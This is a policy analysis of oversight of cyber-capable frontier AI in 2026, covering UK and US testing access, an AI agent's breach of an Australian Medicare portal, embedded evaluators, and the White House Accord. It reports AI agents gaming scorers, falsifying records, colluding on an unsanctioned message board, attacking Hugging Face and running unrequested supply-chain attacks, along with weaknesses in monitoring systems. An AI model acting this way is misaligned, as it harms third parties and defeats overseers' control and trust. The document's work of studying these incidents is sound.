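UK AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. UK AISI has since signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and announced a collaboration with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day that CAISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft.

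All of this is voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Developers do benefit from sharing, since the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that working with the two agencies strengthened the safeguards on the company's products. But free expert testing is a weak incentive if the White House objects, because it can harm a developer far more than the UK government can.

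### What the UK's published tests added

UK AISI's main contribution has been to publish results that developers did not write. The table shows its tests of whole simulated attacks.

| Published | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (32 steps, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
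| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between April and May reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive because, according to ARY News, no model had completed that simulation before.

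Other tests also pointed to fast progress. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though two models are too few to establish whether the trend itself had changed.

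In July, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. More attempts at these simulations would not fix this problem. A success is weak evidence of a model's capability until someone has read the transcript to see how the model achieved it.

In September, UK AISI published a test of whether a model stays within the limits of its task. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI gave it a security test inside a simulated internet, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

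UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The institute's main doubt was whether Astra had noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model that believes nothing is real might attack more freely than it would on the open internet. But other models had already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a UK AISI test. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on 28 July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's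 Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The incident makes the Astra result harder to dismiss, although the models and the task were different. It also shows that giving a model to an outside tester has risks. UK AISI disclosed the incident itself and said in October that it had tightened its testing environment but still had work to do.

The December test changed understanding of the models' abilities most. In April, UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* took the results to mean that it could not do so reliably. For Zero Energy, the institute spent five months building a tougher network, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The institute did not deliberately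 include an attack route for the models to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the fictional company's research.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it would probably succeed at least three-quarters of the time under the same conditions. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). TRT Haber's figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are apparently for one unusually fast run.

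The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The models had no safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. The network was also smaller than most organisations' networks and, unlike them, used no cloud services. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, although the models had no login credentials. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they could get in.

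UK AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or human help might let the models do more. That is a reasonable claim about the models' abilities, but the danger to a real company could be lower than the results suggest, because the company may have people watching its network.

The NCSC used the result to advise British organisations. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK business networks on their own. He told organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that the result does not show a model could evade a capable security team.

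OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the version customers received had tighter safeguards. The UK had early access to the model but no power over its release, and the institute published its findings about two weeks after the model went on sale.

### The White House asks to go first

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left UK AISI out of the model's pre-release tests, the first time it had done so. The institute was testing the previous version, Mythos 5, as recently as late July.

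A possible explanation came on 24 September. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says that Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official defended the request, which makes the report stronger than one based only on an anonymous leak. The parties responded as follows:

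- The senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make its own systems secure before sharing the models with partners. He or she called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The White House itself did not immediately comment.
- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, reports the Greek news site Enikos. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, it had said that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.
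- OpenAI did not immediately respond to Politico or Reuters.
- UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. He added that it still tested some of the most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.
- A UK government spokesperson said that these risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would keep working with the US on testing.

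Nobody has publicly confirmed that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states the connection as fact, while Mint says only that Anthropic "appears" to have complied. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had the model. This shows that Anthropic did not single out the institute, but it does not explain the restriction.

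The official's description of a long-standing policy is consistent with UK AISI's earlier access if American testers went first each time. But the request, as reported, had no deadline. If a developer releases a model before the US review ends, testers who have to wait for that review can't test the model before release.

The American argument has some merit. A model that can find flaws in US government systems endangers them, and each additional tester is another place from which it could leak or cause an accident. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and they have to wait while a delay protects American users. Keeping a model from UK AISI also deprives Americans of independent test results, because the US stopped publishing CAISI's evaluations in June.

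The request also forced the companies to disappoint either a valued tester or their own government. UK officials told the Financial Times that the loss of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If the companies were following a White House request, the US government was at least partly responsible for the shift.

In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, reports that the UK would again be able to test models before release. The Telegraph had reported that the White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for the change. He did not name all the models, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them, and he published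 no terms. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The December test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the reversal took effect, at least for OpenAI. But the UK regained its access by lobbying, and the US could ask developers to withhold models again without changing any law or breaking any published agreement.

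### Access for the EU and other allies

Allied governments have sought access to models both to test them and to use them for defence. Mythos Preview caused alarm far beyond the United States. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* lists a 2026 article by Mozur and Satariano whose headline describes emergency responses from central banks and intelligence agencies around the world, while Anthropic decided who could have the model.

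NATO and the EU agency ENISA reportedly have access to Mythos Preview, but little else is known about Glasswing's foreign members because Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June. OpenAI held briefings on GPT-5.4-Cyber in April to get Five Eyes governments vetted and signed up, but Axios does not say which ones joined.

ENISA's reported access is the clearest sign that an EU body could use one of these models, but it does not mean that all 27 member states could. ENISA helps governments with cybersecurity and cannot scan every hospital's software itself. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach "much further", but the release of Mythos 5.1 three months later was American-only.

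Anthropic opened applications for Mythos 5.1 on 6 October, so any foreign applicant it accepted would have started at least 35 days after the first American users. UK AISI's earlier measurements suggest that open-weight models catch up in 4 to 7 months. If that holds for this model, the delay took up between a sixth and more than a quarter of the time before open-weight models match it.

The US government also has some influence over which defenders get access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Under its own rules, Anthropic reviews every application for its highest access tier with the US government,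 which supports part of the CNBC report. A European power company that wants this access may therefore need the goodwill of a foreign government, and there are no published criteria for how that government decides.

Countries without early access can still learn from testers' findings. UK AISI agreed in May to exchange research findings and evaluation methods with Australia's AI safety institute, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. These arrangements help governments judge the danger, but they do not provide a model for repairing software. The UK has also started using AI for such repairs. Narayan said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, though he did not say how many were real.

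### The Australian Medicare breach

An AI model can also affect a government that never asked to use it. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later confirmed that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Australian officials announced it on 23 September.

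The Mitiga executive who wrote about such incidents in TechRadar counted 84 days between a breach and OpenAI's notice to Australia. If he meant this breach, the agent gained access on 18 June, and the delay had three parts.

| Period | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery in August | 44 to 74 days | OpenAI, by monitoring its agent better, or the portal's operators |
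| Discovery to notice on 10 September | 10 to 40 days | OpenAI |
| Notice to public disclosure on 23 September | 13 days | The Australian government |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, so a notification deadline that ran from discovery would not have covered it. OpenAI had the best chance of noticing that the agent had left its task, because the agent was its own. Better logging and faster review of what agents do on the internet would probably have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

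The second period is harder to excuse. A short first warning does not require a complete investigation, though OpenAI may have needed time to work out which systems its agent had entered and what it had taken. With such a warning, a system's owner can preserve its logs, close the way in and check whether anyone else has used it. Coordinated disclosure already gives owners an early private warning of software flaws, and an intrusion is more urgent than a flaw that perhaps nobody has exploited.

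OpenAI had begun briefing members of the Five Eyes, which includes Australia, on its cyber products in April, but these contacts did not produce a quick warning. Anthropic's promises after the Fable 5 dispute would not have covered a case like this, because they commit the company to notify US officials. Foreign governments also cannot enforce the voluntary incident practices that US agencies published in October.

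The Australian parliament held a hearing in October. A hearing can make a company explain itself in public, which is one part of Bovens's definition of accountability. Making a company face consequences for a late warning requires a law or contract with a deadline that covers breaches both at home and abroad.

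## Open-source maintainers, independent evaluators and public-interest groups

Australia's parliament could at least hold a hearing, but people outside government have no such power over a developer, even though many of them do work that restricted releases depend on. The term "civil society" covers four roles here: repairing shared software, testing models, investigating incidents, and speaking for the public that an attack would harm.

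| Role | Access | Money | Influence on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing shared software: maintainers and the organisations that support them | Their own code, the reports they receive and, for some, a restricted model | Donations and usage credits from developers; many maintainers work unpaid | Cannot stop one, but can slow the reporting of flaws |
| Testing models: specialist evaluators, mostly nonprofits | Whatever the developer agrees to | Mostly their own funds, sometimes with free credits from the developer | Cannot stop one, but can publish criticism, sometimes only with the developer's approval |
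| Investigating incidents: a few of the same evaluators | Records that the developer hands over afterwards | No fee in the Hugging Face case, but free credits | Comes too late for the incident itself, but may affect later safeguards |
| Speaking for the public: rights, consumer and policy groups | Mostly public documents | Their own funds | Can campaign, and can press officials who have legal powers |

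### Donations, credits and maintainers' time

Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security and the credits of up to $100 million that it offered with Project Glasswing are not directly comparable. Anthropic sets the price of what the credits buy, and the programme's partners include companies as rich as Apple and JPMorganChase.

The donations are also small relative to the number of flaws. Divided among the 1,094 serious open-source flaws that outside firms had confirmed by 22 May, they come to about $3,700 per flaw. That might pay a skilled programmer for a few days, and the donations also have to cover any flaws the model finds later.

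Maintainers, such as curl's Daniel Stenberg, comment mostly on the time that even good AI-written reports take. Credits do little about this, since someone still has to review every patch a model drafts. Wider access has the same limit. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue, for example, but a better tool doesn't give volunteers more free time. Paying maintainers directly would probably help more.

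Maintainers cannot stop a release, but they partly control what it achieves because only they can ship the repairs. A developer could give them influence over the timing by agreeing to hold back a model's general release until they had fixed a certain share of the flaws it had found. This condition makes more sense for general release than for an access programme, where it would keep other defenders waiting.

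### Testing from outside and from inside

Independent evaluators usually test a model over a remote connection, and the developer decides what they can reach through it. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) had access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. This was a lot of access, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of the post, so readers could at least take them into account.

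Evaluators can still criticize developers bluntly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of an Anthropic Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence of the overall risk. The review may have embarrassed Anthropic, but METR could not require the company to change anything.

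Advocacy groups also grade developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such grades make companies easy to compare, but their accuracy depends on the information used to assign them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. That information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

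Remote testing also misses risks from how a company uses its own models. An evaluator who sends questions to a model cannot see which systems the company's internal agents can reach, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access as an employee doing similar work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that banks and nuclear plants already accept on-site inspection.

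METR first tried embedding an evaluator at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One weakness made Anthropic much less likely to monitor some of the agents' activity. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find things that remote testers would miss, although it comes from one person's work on part of one company's system.

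### Six days inside OpenAI

The second embedded assessment investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what its agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under.

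The three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI had planned for two days on site at the end of July. It invited the investigators back for two more days after they asked how it had put the data together, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts and another two days after they pointed out gaps. Even so, if they had divided the transcripts and read them only on site, each would have had to read about 70 extremely long transcripts a day.

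ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. Some of its tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw did not allow the required exploit. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from them. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board, where many worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer.

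About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had used the message board for more than two days before they joined the attack, so a monitor that noticed the board might have prevented it.

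Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at OpenAI's infrastructure data. The records were missing a small part of the agents' activity. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified entries on a small scale. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose work they describe as often unreliable.

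Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that those agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the investigators admit much the same in their own report, so the totals of 1,200 and 700 are best read as estimates. The account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends on interpreting their reasoning.

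The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published its internal findings the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so their investigation could not show whether OpenAI's fixes would work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days after publishing its report.

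OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits to run their analysis.

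Wijk and colleagues also worried that if their report made OpenAI regret inviting them, other developers might keep outsiders away after the next incident. They admit that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but investigators who need a developer's invitation will always have some incentive to avoid displeasing developers.

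### What became of "employee-like access"

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open.

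Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had started to give METR this access by 15 October. Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

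A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with much narrower assignments:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The two organisations were still negotiating a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
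- Transluce will examine the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length as six weeks.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares the most detailed arrangement at each company with what Charnock and colleagues recommend. The company columns rely on the companies' and Apollo's own descriptions, as reported by CNA and by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

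| | Recommended | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and approved staff |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Four months |
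| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Sensitive information only, never because a finding is unfavourable | Narrowly defined; METR can challenge them publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

Anthropic's arrangement is fairly close to its promise, at least on paper, but OpenAI's is not. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI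 before having a substantive conversation.

This restriction is probably more damaging than the short time limits. An assessor can ask for a document only if someone has revealed that it exists, and staff who know where the problems are may not want OpenAI to know they pointed them out. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection because a report full of refusals would look bad, but readers still would not learn what the employee said.

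OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The lack of standards explains some caution, but Altman made his promise despite it. thezvi welcomes the programme but points out that OpenAI's announcement linked it to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the sentence linking the two.

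OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they include time for the company to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a security weakness, which attackers could exploit if it were published before a fix, but less sense for a finding that a company broke a commitment, since readers can't exploit that.

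OpenAI's four assignments concern how models behave during training and internal use, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. They have little to do with deciding who should get a cyber-capable model, and none covers whether Daybreak's vetting works or whether Astra's safeguards are strong enough for general release. Transluce may get closer to these questions in a second assessment planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions.

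Even under the design that Charnock and colleagues recommend, evaluators could not block a release and would have to rely on others to do so. They would take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board or another oversight body. In time, they could also go to a government agency if the company failed to act.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture seems to conflict with this. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other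 significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic does at least give its newer evaluators less access and fewer publication rights than it gives METR.

Goodfire's independence is also in question. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but thezvi still thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work for OpenAI.

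Nonprofits avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, but they then need other funding. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian doubts that the field has a viable business model. Free credits cover part of the need, but, like fees, they come from the company under investigation. Without them, METR and Redwood would have had to find about $400,000 for a few weeks' analysis or examine far less of the evidence.

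Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait for a period before moving between developers and evaluators. They also recommend standard terms, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, and urgent work on other ways to pay for assessments. These proposals would probably bring work to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, where some of the paper's authors work, but would also restrict those organizations. A common fund that all developers paid into, and that chose the evaluators itself, would address the conflict of interest more directly than disclosure.

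### Protection for researchers and the staff who talk to them

A researcher who tests a model without an agreement with its developer takes a legal risk. Trying to get past the safeguards on a public model may break the developer's terms of use, so the company could close the researcher's account or sue. If the test reaches someone else's computer, the researcher may also face hacking charges. Good intentions are hard to prove from a log because a careful test of a cyber safeguard can look exactly like attempted misuse.

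A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from such consequences if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would protect only people who follow established best practices, and they should not leave victims with no one to hold liable. A developer could start by promising not to sue or ban researchers who report a bypass privately and use only their own systems. Legislation would give stronger protection because a developer cannot promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges.

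The people who found the Fable 5 bypass worked for Amazon, which has its own lawyers and a chief executive who could call the Treasury secretary. An independent researcher who found it would have had neither. Without protection, that researcher might reasonably say nothing, and Anthropic would then learn of the weakness only when someone misused it.

Embedded evaluators have permission to do their work, but they face other legal problems. A court may order them to hand over what they have learned, as one ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes its findings. Such clauses might persuade a reluctant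 company to take part, but they would also let it suppress the reports the public most needs.

Employees who speak to evaluators may need protection even more. Shortly before it announced its four assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which account is correct.

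Whoever is right, the dismissals may make others more cautious. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if employees knew in advance what they could safely say. If OpenAI's account of the dismissals is accurate, it would give up little by adopting a written rule that no one will lose their job for truthfully answering an approved evaluator's questions.

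### Who speaks for the people an attack would harm?

There is no public sign that any rights, consumer or humanitarian group had a part in the federal framework or in the decisions to restrict Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. Officials may have spoken to such groups privately, but the published accounts name only companies.

Public-interest groups have therefore had to make their requests from outside. They mostly ask for openness and independence, for example that the White House publish the framework and that nonpartisan experts judge the models. There has been much less public discussion of which hospitals or aid agencies should get access first, perhaps because outsiders know little about how anyone makes that choice.

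Some groups have had more success by going to officials with power over a company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a public-interest coalition, describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. The coalition considers the most important one to be a duty on directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity when they make safety and security decisions. If releasing a dangerous model counts as such a decision, the directors should not consider the expected revenue. The coalition cannot enforce this duty itself, so its influence depends on the attorneys general.

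There are good reasons to limit the technical work to a few experts. Each extra person who sees an unrepaired flaw or an unreleased model could leak it. Few organisations are qualified, and Charnock and colleagues expect that those organisations will have to take staff off other work to carry out embedded assessments. A consumer group could not have interpreted 1,300 agent transcripts better than METR and Redwood did.

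Knowing how a model works does not settle who should get it first, or how soon a developer should warn someone whose system its agent has entered. These decisions determine who bears the losses when something goes wrong. The evaluators are mostly specialists in AI behaviour, and developers chose them, so they have no better claim to make these decisions than the patients or benefit claimants who depend on the affected systems. Representatives of those patients and claimants could discuss access rules, warning times and appeals without seeing any exploits.

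Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, a possible evaluator that has experienced such an attack. Including it would bring a victim's experience into the process. But as a technology company with its own engineers and models, Hugging Face could hardly represent a hospital that has neither.

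## The White House Accord and outside audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have an independent auditor check its safety controls. METR and the other embedded evaluators already worked inside developers by invitation, and each company still chooses its own auditor under the Accord. But a signatory that refuses any outside audit would now be breaking a public promise to the president.

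### Four layers of controls

The Accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text:

- Internal controls: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
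- An internal team: its members make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator: this independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
- A board committee: independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

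*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the same terms, though it appeared in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either, so the Accord does not cover Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2.

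Mascellino links the wording about hacking to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI went beyond their test environments. The Accord addresses that danger more directly than the release of cyber-capable models. None of the four layers covers who may use a restricted model, when a company must hold back a release, or how soon it must warn the owner of a system its agent has entered.

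The accord also lacks most of what would make it enforceable. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no government certification. It does not name the auditors or give detailed standards for what they must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

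The companies agreed to meet regularly and write standards themselves, which could expose them to antitrust claims. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits that accuse AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. Agreeing on how to test models is much more ordinary than agreeing to slow development, but the companies' lawyers may still prefer standards that commit them to little.

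### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Calling it morally binding has no legal effect, but companies that saw the government force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June have practical reasons not to disappoint the president.

Supporters argue that self-policing is fast and puts responsibility on the people who understand the systems. The executives signed the Accord at the end of a White House lunch, while a law can take years. The National Law Review argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and that independent testing is already familiar from banking, healthcare and manufacturing. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" because every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review. That is true only if Microsoft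 is not counted as a major lab. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, adds Trump's concern that political interference could hold the industry back in the United States' race with China.

Voluntary schemes have some historical support. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examined fifty older ways of controlling risky decisions and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, began as an agreement among banks and only later became binding by statute. But the researchers chose the fifty cases, and they were less likely to include voluntary schemes that had ended unnoticed. The study therefore shows that a voluntary start can lead to firmer controls, but not how often it does.

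The argument about obsolete rules is sound for a law that specifies how a classifier must work, but it hardly applies to one that requires a company to hire an auditor and publish the result. The Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though only over time. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation even though some industry leaders had recently asked for it.

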